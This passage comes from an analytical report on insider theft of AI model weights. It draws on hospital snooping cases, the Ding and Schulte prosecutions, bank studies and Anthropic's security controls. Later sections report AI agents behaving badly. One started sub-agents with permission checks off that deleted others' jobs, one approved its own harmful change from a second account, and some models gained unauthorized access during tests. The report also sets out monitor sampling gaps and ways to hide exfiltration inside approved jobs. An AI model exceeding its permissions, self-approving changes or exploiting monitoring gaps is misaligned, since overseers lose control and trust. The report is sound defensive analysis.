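Part of the explanation may be that Cranford and colleagues set the odds so that attacking after a warning was worth exactly zero on average, the same as withdrawing. In the model, people withdraw when the two are equal, as with the 120 warnings in the example above, but real people apparently don't. The stakes were also tiny, and the players had instructions to steal. A nurse who might lose her job would probably take a warning more seriously.

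An auditor could allow for this by warning less often. If a hospital warned on 60 of the 200 alerts instead of 120, with the same 20 investigations, the chance of an audit after a warning would rise from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. A warned snooper would then expect to lose 400 by going ahead, but only 30% of snoopers would see a warning. No hospital has measured how staff respond to different odds of an audit, so it is unclear whether 60 warnings would stop more people than 120.

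## AI developers: who can reach the weights and what is logged

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent nearly a year copying confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account. Like the hospital staff, he had permission to read what he misused. The court case lets us trace an insider's actions at an AI developer step by step, although the files he took did not contain model weights.

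### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, describes how prosecutors believed he got the files out:

1. On his Google laptop, he copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes, an ordinary note-taking program.
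2. He converted the notes into PDF files.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

This evaded Google's data loss prevention system, software that looks for confidential material leaving a network, presumably because the new PDFs lacked whatever the software recognized in the originals.

Ding's uploads began on May 21, 2022, and continued until May 2, 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* At trial they cited more than 2,000 pages, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports a government count of 105 confidential documents. Over 346 days, 1,000 files is about three a day and 2,000 pages is about six, which is little for an engineer who handles documents all day. A volume-based alarm sensitive enough to flag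 Ding would have flagged nearly everyone at Google.

There were other signs. In June 2022 a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company without telling Google. Prosecutors say that in December 2023 he had another employee scan his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. Comparing badge scans with his login locations could have exposed this, if he was logging in at all.

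The Justice Department did not explain how Ding was caught when it announced the charges and the verdict. Google's software evidently did not stop him while he was copying. He was still an employee in December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August. The judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying, that he would benefit the Chinese government, according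 to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

The trade secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months. On September 1 the judge exceeded that range, sentencing Ding to 12 months less a day and calling the theft brazen. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

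The stolen trade secrets concerned Google's specialized AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. These would help a competitor build a computer for training models, but they would not let anyone run a Google model. As of December 2026, no developer or prosecutor appears to have publicly reported a case of an employee taking a model's weights. Perhaps nobody has done it, but a developer might also have missed a theft or dealt with one quietly.

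### Who and what reads the weights

Inside a developer, programs read the weights far more often than people do. The table gives the main uses:

| Use | What reads the weights | What staff usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Jobs on large clusters of chips, which keep changing the weights and save copies along the way | To start, watch and repair the jobs |
| Evaluation | A program that puts test questions to the model | The model's answers |
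| Serving customers | Server software on many machines, each group with its own copy | To maintain the software |
| Research | Programs that fine-tune the model or examine the numbers inside it | Sometimes the numbers themselves |

Most evaluators need no more access to the weights than a customer has. Researchers who study how a model works inside are harder to accommodate, though a tool can often run their analysis and return only the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed plans in October 2024 that included giving researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights", according to the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

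Some people who are not permitted to open the weights files could still get at them. An engineer who can change the server software could make it copy the weights elsewhere, because the software already has permission to read them. An administrator of the machines might be able to do the same. Anthropic's 2024 plans addressed the risk from engineers by requiring a second person to review changes to production code.

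Some of the machines belong to other companies. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic offers its main models through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version for American government users runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access. It does not specify whether Anthropic sees the partners' logs or how it checks them.

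### Asking a second person

Anthropic's 2025 description of its controls includes a rule that would be unworkable in an emergency department. An employee who needs the weights must do the following:

1. Log in with a physical security key.
2. Give a reason.
3. Get approval from a second person at the time of the request.

The permission then expires automatically after a limited time.

Here a colleague reads the reason before the access happens, whereas nobody may ever read the reason given in response to a hospital's attestation notice. Anthropic also points out that there is less to monitor when nobody has standing access, because each access is a separate event with a start and an end.

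The protection this gives depends on what the second person does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes 20 requests a day, 250 days a year, and that one request in five years is a theft. The approvers would see 24,999 honest requests for each dishonest one. They could easily start approving out of habit, as Vancouver Coastal suspected its staff were doing when they clicked through the declaration in its records system. A thief who works on the model would also have a good reason to give for the request, possibly a true one.

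The rule still helps against such a thief. They have to tell a named colleague, who can ask questions at the time, that they are opening the weights, and each further attempt adds another record. Whether this deters people is unknown. Anthropic has not published how often approvers refuse requests.

### Slowing the copy down

Ding's method exploited the fact that documents are small. Weights are not, and Anthropic uses this against thieves by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a copy has size $S$ in bytes and the limit is $r$ bits per second, the copy takes

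$$T = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The February 2026 report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". The table assumes 2 terabytes, and 20 megabytes for a set of documents like Ding's:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 16 seconds |
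| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 2.7 minutes |

A thief could shrink the weights file by storing each number less precisely. A copy at a quarter of the original precision would take a quarter of the time to transfer and might still run well enough to be useful. Converting the file, as Ding did, would not help much. Encryption can disguise what the file is but leaves it about the same size.

Developers can't set the limit on outgoing data near zero, because the servers that hold the weights must also send answers to customers. A service that sends a billion answers a day, each 2,000 characters long, sends about 2 terabytes a day. A thief who could hide stolen data in an extra 1% of traffic would have a full 2-terabyte copy of the weights in 100 days. Developers therefore have to know what normal traffic looks like on each route. Anthropic reported that setting limits had forced it to find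 out how data was flowing out of its systems, which helped it detect and respond to problems.

In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. In its February 2026 report, it claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

The limits also don't stop an insider from running the model on the developer's own machines, with its safety filters off, and taking the answers without copying the weights.

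### Ten controls, and who they stop

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls, and in February 2026 it described ten of them. Many of these guard against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password or infected a laptop. The table compares how each control affects that outsider and an engineer who is allowed to request access. The judgments are rough because Anthropic describes each control in only a sentence or two.

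| Control | Outsider with a stolen password | Engineer who may request access |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows the copy | Slows the copy |
| Approval by a second employee | Must fool a colleague | Needs a believable reason |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Blocks most malware | Little effect |
| Physical security keys | Blocks most logins | None, since the engineer has a key |
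| Only approved devices can log in | Blocks most logins | None, since the engineer has one |
| No writing of weights to outside storage | Closes one way out | Closes one way out |
| Hourly login for privileged accounts | Shortens the attack | None, since the engineer can log in again |
| Separate network zones | Keeps the attacker from spreading | Keeps the engineer to permitted zones |
| Central logs with automatic detection of anomalies | May raise an alarm | May raise an alarm if the theft looks unlike work |
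| Requests accepted only from approved locations | Blocks most remote use | None, since the engineer works there |

Half of the ten do little or nothing about the engineer. Anomaly detection, one of the others, depends on improper access looking different from proper access, which was also the weakness of the Michigan software and its rivals in hospitals.

Anthropic's controls had exceptions in 2025, when the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the company again listed ten controls that August but blacked out caveats to six of them. The company didn't reveal which six, so readers can't tell whether the caveats apply to the requirement for a second person's approval.

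Anthropic's 2024 list of controls includes decoys, such as fake model weights, which deserve more attention than they usually get. Nobody has a work reason to open a fake file, so an auditor doesn't have to pick out the suspicious access from millions of legitimate ones. Farrah Fawcett's test at UCLA worked in a similar way. But an engineer who works with the real weights every day will know where they are and has no reason to open a decoy. Decoys are more likely to catch intruders and curious staff from other teams, along with the occasional honest person or program searching through folders. The 2025 description mentions decoys but doesn't repeat that any of them imitate weights.

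Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025, just inside its target of 5 to 10%. It gave no separate figure for those who investigate insiders. Its 2024 plans included a formal insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks.

### What "sophisticated insider" means

Anthropic's 2025 controls belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. On May 14, 2025, the company changed a policy footnote to exclude more insiders from the people the ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's control. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under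 the standard.

The word "sophisticated" suggests a trained spy, but the policy defines it by access:

- A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process the weights.
- A sophisticated insider has permanent access to such systems, or can request temporary access.

Under this definition, an engineer who is allowed to request access to the weights is a sophisticated insider, even if they know nothing about espionage. The standard nominally covers "internal employees", but the footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. A hospital with an equivalent rule would promise to stop only those snoopers who have no account on its records system.

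Anthropic says it excludes states from the standard because the model would not add much to what they can already do. That reason doesn't apply to an engineer, who could sell the weights to a criminal group that the standard is supposed to keep out. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic is more candid about why it excludes insiders, saying that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had managed so far.

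The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim its controls would stop these people, although its requirement for a second person's approval applies to them above all. Developers that make no such statement may be no better protected. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report kept the exclusion and added that no leading developer could currently defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic has an interest in how it compares with its competitors, but it included itself in this assessment.

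### RAND's levels and the 2026 policy

Many of these ideas appear in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organization RAND published in 2024. It recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up insider threat programs. It also recommended tests by outside experts who imitate real attackers, and hardware that protects the weights even while a program is using them.

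RAND sorted defenses into five security levels by the attackers they would probably stop. Level 3 would stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 even those powers' top-priority operations. RAND's level 3 is easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASL-3, but RAND's level covers insiders, while ASL-3 leaves out those with access to the weights.

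The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace a company's research staff or greatly speed up AI progress. By then, it says, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need controls that bind the most privileged engineers and everyone else, "up to and including the company's CEO".

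Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's plans for itself are separate and less strict. One of them, called "eyes on everything", is to keep logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside reading of the policy, notes that the company accepts that missing these goals would reflect poorly on it.

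### Agents that hold credentials

Anthropic wants to monitor AI systems as well as people because developers now give their models access to company computers. These models can act as AI agents, running programs and taking many steps toward a goal by themselves. Anthropic gave this change as one reason for rewriting the policy in 2026, since models were mostly chat programs when it wrote the first version in 2023.

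An agent usually gets its permissions from an employee. If the log records only the employee's account, an auditor can't tell whether the person or the agent opened a file. UCLA had this problem when Lawanda Jackson used her supervisor's password. The agent can also do things the employee didn't ask for. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

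According to rud.is, the August 2026 report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a log. It has since added controls that would probably have kept the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

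Where Anthropic does monitor its agents, it publishes how much of the traffic it samples. The table applies the formula for HagaZiekenhuis's random checks to these rates. It gives the chance that the system sees at least one of 10, 100 or 1,000 requests, if it samples each one independently:

| Type of internal traffic | Share sampled | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
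| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Other traffic that uses tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Sampling a request helps only if the model that reviews it detects that something is wrong. The system passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. According to rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from its own models all happened in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%.

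Some of those incidents took months to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after an outside contractor's test environment mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. Congress, the first incident occurred in April 2026. Anthropic began its review on July 23, a reactive audit prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier.

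None of these incidents involved a theft of weights, but one is relevant to the rule requiring a second person's approval. While the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing AI models, an agent proposed a harmful change to someone else's software project and then approved it from a second account it controlled. A developer that counts two accounts as two people could also let an agent approve its own change. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files, so it will have to decide which approvals must come from a human.

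### Numbers that nobody has published

Anthropic's sampling rates cover what its models do. No developer appears to have published comparable figures on staff who open the weights. An outsider who wanted to judge the controls would need at least these:

- how many people and programs can read the weights, or can request access
- what share of those accesses the logs record, and how often logging fails
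- how many requests the second person refuses
- how many alerts there are in a week, how many of them someone investigates, and how many turn out to be real
- how long it takes to detect a staged theft, and how many staged thefts nobody detects

A log can stop without anyone noticing. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people hired by outside vendors to rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations, which it could do only because it had stored them, and found no sign of worrying misuse.

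Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since a thief would like to know which systems have no alarm. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for aggregate figures. A thief would not learn how to do better from knowing that a company took a median of nine days to detect staged thefts. Hospital regulators publish more damaging details than that about named institutions.

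The closest thing to a published test is of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get around it and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also reports hiring outside experts to imitate attacks on its security, and its 2024 plans included simulated thefts by insiders, but it has not published how many succeeded.

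A small number of staged thefts would already be informative. If a developer stages $n$ of them and catches every one, it can be 95% confident that its true rate of detection is at least

$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

Catching ten out of ten staged thefts would show a detection rate of at least 74%, and catching 30 out of 30 would show at least 90%. The staff who read the alerts must not know about the test, and the pretend thieves should include engineers with real access, who can give their colleagues a believable reason for opening the weights.

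## What the hospital cases have in common, and how model weights differ

In most of the hospital cases, the access log held the evidence long before anyone searched it. Hospitals that knew a patient was in the news usually searched within days, while those that waited for a complaint or a tip took months or years.

Another case fits this pattern. Around 2013 an employee of Montefiore Medical Center in New York stole data on more than 12,500 patients and sold it to an identity theft ring. The hospital found out when law enforcement alerted it in 2015, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Montefiore settled with HHS for $4.75 million (HHS, 2024). McGuireWoods' *OCR Continues Holding Healthcare Entities Accountable for Protected Health Information Breaches* lists a failure to review audit logs regularly among the potential violations.

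In Regina, Saskatchewan, a medical office assistant opened 23 people's records without a work reason. She left the clinic in February 2025 but kept her access until one of the people affected complained in April, according to *Rogue Employee, Repeat Snooping*, a case summary by the law firm Mathews Dinsdale. Investigators then found that she had also opened six other people's records in an earlier job, in 2020 and 2021.

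| Case | What prompted the search | Time from the first improper access to the search |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Lawanda Jackson | A tabloid story about Farrah Fawcett | About four years |
| Finnish hospital | A nurse's suspicion of her colleagues | At least four years, by which time the entries were gone |
| Montefiore | A tip from law enforcement | About two years |
| Nottingham | Letters from the victims' lawyers | About 20 months |
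| Regina clinic | A complaint from someone whose record she had opened | About six months |
| HagaZiekenhuis | The number of people who had opened a television star's file | About three months at most |
| Vancouver | The names of the attack's victims | Two days |
| UCLA, Britney Spears in 2008 | Her admission | None, because audits began the same day |

These cases make access logs look less effective than they are. The hospital in the email trial, for example, wrote to some of its snoopers on the night they looked, and a hospital that catches snoopers that quickly rarely makes the news. Still, privacy staff in England told the National Data Guardian that hospitals often learn of snooping from complaints and colleagues.

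An access log is very useful once somebody has a name to search for. In Newfoundland and Labrador, a patient complained about one employee, and an audit of the patient's record found that the employee had opened it once, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Report PH-2026-001 Released* (2026). A routine check probably would not have caught that single access. But a log doesn't record what people do with the information afterwards. In Saskatchewan, a pharmacy technician told two acquaintances over Snapchat about a patient's pregnancy and later her hospital admission. The health authority at first told the patient that nobody had improperly opened her records, according to Mathews Dinsdale's *Snapchat Disclosure of Patient Information*, but the privacy commissioner later found a breach.

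Targeted audits worked well in Vancouver, at HagaZiekenhuis and at UCLA in 2008, because the hospitals searched the files that people were most likely to snoop in. Deciding who had snooped took much longer. In Nottingham the first screening took a day, but the trust was still holding disciplinary hearings a year later.

Training and attestation notices did not stop some curious employees around Vancouver, and signed privacy pledges did not stop some at UCLA. Nobody counted the employees these measures did stop, so the measures may still be useful.

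### Records and weights compared

The table compares hospital records with model weights. Developers publish very little about access to weights, so the right-hand column is based partly on Anthropic's descriptions of its own controls and partly on inference.

| | Patient records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized people | Thousands (12,000 users in one week at Michigan) | Probably far fewer, but no developer gives a number |
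| Logged events | Millions a week | Perhaps thousands a week that people start, and many more that programs start |
| Recorded reason | Usually none, or a box the user ticked | A job record, and at Anthropic a stated reason and a colleague's approval |
| Usual motive | Curiosity, sometimes money | Money, a grievance, or pressure from a state or criminal group |
| Harm from one access | One patient's privacy | Possibly the loss of the whole model |
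| Who would notice | The patient, relatives, reporters | Probably nobody outside the company |

Hospital staff often snoop out of curiosity, but few people are curious about a file full of numbers, so a developer should have little casual snooping to sort through. However, casual snooping also gives hospitals early warnings. In Nova Scotia, auditors watching the records of shooting victims caught people who had been looking up acquaintances for years. A developer probably won't get many such warnings before a theft.

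### Known files and recorded jobs

A hospital auditor has to guess which of perhaps hundreds of thousands of patients a snooper will look up, but an AI developer knows in advance which files a thief would want. The developer can therefore treat every read of the weights as a hospital treats access to a celebrity's record. This works only if the developer has a complete list of the files, because a thief needs only one unlisted copy. The list has to include the copies saved during training, those held by cloud partners, and the compressed versions engineers make for testing.

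The developer can also check a read against a record of the work. Engineers normally open weights through a scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, and the scheduler keeps its own record of each job. Software could match a read by account $u$ of file $w$ on machine $m$ at time $t$ to a job if:

- $u$ started the job
- the job lists $w$ among its inputs
- the job was running on $m$ at time $t$
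- somebody other than $u$ approved it

A nurse opens a chart without first starting a computing job that could explain why, so the Michigan researchers had to infer her reason from appointments and other people's behavior. At an AI developer, the job record exists before the job reads the model weights.

### Twenty reads a week

Suppose people start $N$ reads of the weights a week and software matches a share $m$ of them to a job. The number left to investigate is

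$$U = N(1-m).$$

If 99% of 2,000 weekly reads are matched, 20 remain. At two hours each, one person could investigate all of them in a 40-hour week. By comparison, the Michigan software left about 270,000 accesses a week unexplained.

Both inputs are invented. The result changes a lot with other assumptions:

| Reads a week | Share matched | Reads left over | Hours at two per read |
|---|---|---|---|
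| 2,000 | 99% | 20 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 94%, as at Michigan | 120 | 240 |
| 20,000 | 99% | 200 | 400 |
| 200,000 | 99% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 200,000 | 99.99% | 20 | 40 |

The last two rows are closer to what a developer would face if it included reads that programs start by themselves. A 99.99% match might be possible for those reads, because programs run on schedules and behave much the same each time, but it seems optimistic for reads by people.

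Any one of the 20 reads is still very unlikely to be a theft. If there is one theft in five years, investigators will check about 5,200 unmatched reads and find at most one thief. That is about as bad as at Michigan with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer is better off only because it has few enough unmatched reads to check them all. The person checking them may well stop expecting to find anything by the second year, so the company would have to stage occasional thefts to test whether that person still notices them.

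A developer could reduce the 20 by accepting more kinds of reason, but at Michigan this also made the software explain many more of the random accesses.

Software that can detect when a read is unrelated to the person's job can also block it. Hospitals are reluctant to do this because blocking access could harm patients. Still, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC recommended that health authorities have their new auditing software block access automatically where possible. An AI developer has much less reason to hesitate, since twenty refusals a week would make some engineers lose an hour each. The company would need an emergency override in case a service crashed overnight, but it could review every use of the override the next day.

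### A warning that comes after the copy

The emails in the 2018 trial could only prevent later unauthorized access, and someone who has a full copy of the weights doesn't need to access them again.

A review after the read can still help if the copy takes longer than the review. Let $S$ be the size of the weights in bytes and $D$ the longest time, in seconds, before somebody examines an unmatched read and cuts off the connection. The thief can't finish in time if the limit on outgoing data, in bits per second, is below

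$$r = \frac{8S}{D}.$$

For weights of 2 terabytes, the limits are:

| Longest wait for a review | Full copy | Copy at a quarter of the precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1,111 megabits per second | 278 |
| 1 day | 185 | 46 |
| 3 days, such as a long weekend | 62 | 15 |
| 7 days | 26 | 7 |

A company that reviews its 20 leftover reads once a week would therefore need a much tighter limit than one that reviews them daily. This assumes the weights leave over the network, since an employee could bypass the limit by copying them to a storage drive on a machine that accepts one.

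### Thieves who plan

Hospital snoopers mostly acted on impulse, so banks offer better evidence about planned insider crimes. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) used case files, court records and interviews to examine 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. The insiders had planned 81% of the incidents, and 81% of the insiders were motivated by money. In 87% of the cases they used simple, legitimate commands, which would not have looked like an attack.

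One of them told the researchers that he knew when auditors were likely to check accounts. The end of the month was risky, the end of the quarter more so, and "the end of the year was really hot." He stole between those times. Random audit timing would have removed this advantage, just as random checks of patient files catch people who know which celebrities' files the hospital watches.

A currency trader in the same study had written much of the software his firm used to audit trades, and he kept changing it to hide his own trades. Auditors became suspicious, but their boss, who was also the trader's boss, told them to stop raising concerns in case the trader became frustrated and quit. An AI company desperate to keep a star researcher could easily make the same mistake.

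Auditing or monitoring caught the insider in only 22% of these incidents. After the crime had come to light, system logs identified the culprit in 74%. The hospital logs were similarly more useful for identifying a snooper than for detecting that snooping had occurred.

A later *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 cases of insider fraud, nearly all of which had ended in a conviction. On average, the fraud began more than five years after the insider joined the company and went undetected for almost 32 months. Among cases where the researchers knew how the fraud was discovered, audits had found 41% and monitoring software 6%. As Cummings and colleagues acknowledge, these figures may understate how well the software works, because fraud that it stops early never reaches the police.

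Neither study is a good sample of insider theft. Both include only cases that somebody detected and reported, so they miss the thieves who hid best. Most of the cases involved tampering with money or accounts. Only four of the 23 incidents in the earlier study involved stealing intellectual property, which is the closest match for taking model weights.

With those limits in mind, the later study is somewhat encouraging for developers that require a second person's approval. Of the 53 cases where the researchers knew whether the offender had an accomplice, only four involved another employee. If the company had required approval, nearly all the other offenders would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague. Some presumably could have done so but had no need to under the existing rules.

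Model weights are also easier to guard because of their size. Some of the bank employees read customers' details over the phone or copied them out by hand, and Cummings and colleagues saw virtually no technical way to detect this. Two terabytes of weights are too large to steal that way. But an engineer could still describe a training method to a competitor, and file-access logs wouldn't help with that.

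### A theft inside a legitimate job

Reviewing the 20 leftover reads would catch someone who opens the weights when no job explains the read. But an engineer planning a theft can avoid this by adding a few lines to a real, approved job so that it also writes a second copy of the weights somewhere else. The account, file, machine, time and approval all match, so the read is among the 1,980 that nobody examines.

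If a share $c$ of thieves work this way, matching reads to jobs can catch at most a share $1-c$ of them. Hospital snoopers rarely chose a moment when they had an excuse, so $c$ was fairly low. Among thieves who expect an audit, it could be close to 1. The calculation that leaves 20 cases a week is therefore reassuring about careless or opportunistic staff, but is very little evidence about a careful thief.

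Reviewing a random 20 of the matched reads as well would double the work and give each matched read a 1% chance of being checked. The reviewer would still have to read the job's code closely enough to spot the extra lines.

A better check is to compare what each job writes and sends with what the task needs. An evaluation that reads 2 terabytes should send back a few megabytes of scores. If it writes 2 terabytes, somebody should ask why. This check is much less useful for training jobs, which routinely save copies of the weights. Training jobs are the best cover for a thief, so the developer needs to control where they can write.

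Requiring a job still makes the thief leave a record of an account name, an approver and a time. This record would help investigators if somebody learns of the theft and the record survives.

### The CIA's missing log files

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and was for a time an administrator of the system on which he and his colleagues built them. In 2016 he stole the whole archive. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, describes what he did:

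1. After a dispute with a colleague, the CIA moved him to another branch and took away his rights over a project. He used his administrator powers to give the rights back to himself.
2. The CIA noticed. It warned him and transferred administrator rights to another division.
3. He had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it stayed open.
4. On April 20, 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the archive.
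5. He put the network back as it had been and deleted hundreds of log files.
6. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

The CIA did not realize it had lost anything until WikiLeaks began publishing on March 7, 2017, more than ten months after the theft. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the system did not monitor what users did and had no robust audit of its servers. People also shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable storage.

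A developer could have every read of its weights in a log and still be in this position if the people it needs to watch can edit the log. One protection is to link the entries. For each entry $e_i$, the system calculates a short fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

$H$ is a function whose output changes completely if its input changes at all. If someone deletes or alters entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one stop matching. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system also has to send the latest fingerprint about every minute to a machine that another team runs. That team can then detect changes to the log, and should also treat it as a warning sign if the fingerprints stop arriving.

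This doesn't help if an administrator stops the system from recording the read. The company needs a second record that the administrator can't tamper with, such as a count of the data that left the storage machines. An auditor can then look for data that left without a logged read to account for it.

The CIA did better at protecting a folder that held the finished versions of its tools. It concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never had this folder, partly because it was several terabytes in size and so harder to export. The folder also had better protection, so size may not be the only reason. The files Schulte did take included backups, which AI developers should guard too.

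In early April he restored his own access rights, the kind of small offense that could have alerted the CIA to him. The agency reasonably warned him and changed its rules, but nobody checked whether he still had an open session. Ending all of a person's sessions when their rights change would have closed the route he used.

### Can curious nurses teach anything about spies?

Someone could object that the hospital cases only show how to catch amateurs. A nurse who looks up a pop star's record out of curiosity has no plan and often admits it when asked. A person who steals weights for a foreign intelligence service may have training, money, patience and a prepared cover story.

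The objection is right about deterrence. The people in the email trial had been caught doing something minor and had good reason to stop. A spy who got such an email would be more likely to hurry or take more care than to stop. The success of targeted audits doesn't transfer directly either, because hospitals were looking for people who had no excuse, and a spy would arrange to have one.

The hospital cases are useful mainly for what they show about the organizations. The hospitals kept logs that nobody read, let staff share accounts, and failed to connect warnings held by different departments. Agencies responsible for catching spies made the same mistakes. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until the bureau arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review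 of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). He searched the FBI's computerized case files for secrets to sell. An auditor could have noticed his searches, but the bureau rarely reviewed the logs, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002). Memorial Healthcare System in Florida neglected its logs in the same way.

Hanssen also used the system to follow the FBI's counterespionage work against him, according to Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003). No nurse in the hospital cases could follow an investigation that way. A developer should therefore keep its investigation files and alert rules where engineers with access to the weights can't read them.

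At the CIA, the personnel, medical, security and counterintelligence offices held separate pieces of information about possible insider threats and sometimes failed to put them together. Nottingham also failed to connect its two inquiries about one doctor. A log wouldn't have fixed either problem, because somebody has to have the job of collecting such reports.

State-backed thieves also need ordinary employees. In one case that Cummings and colleagues describe, a criminal offered a bank branch manager $1,000 for each customer's account details. The manager refused, but his father, who had met the criminal in prison, eventually persuaded him. Over three months the manager gave away the details of 25 customers, and the gang stole $228,000. He had no training, and investigators traced him through the access log after customers complained. An intelligence service could recruit an engineer in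 much the same way, but would probably train the engineer better.

The weak point in this reply is that it relies on people who were caught. Schulte gave his files to an organization that published them. If he had given them to a foreign state, the CIA wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss." A developer can learn from the hospital cases how to avoid elementary failures, but not how many competent spies would remain afterward.

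### Nobody to complain

Tenney, Fawcett, the Nottingham families and the woman in Florida who received photographs of her own records all told a hospital something it had not learned from its log. Banks rely on outsiders too. Customers detected 35% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied. Missing money or an incorrect credit report gave them a reason to look.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so the model keeps answering customers, who can't tell that a copy is running elsewhere. At the 23 financial firms, customers raised more than a third of the alarms. A developer whose other detection methods worked as well as those firms' would still lack that source of alarms.

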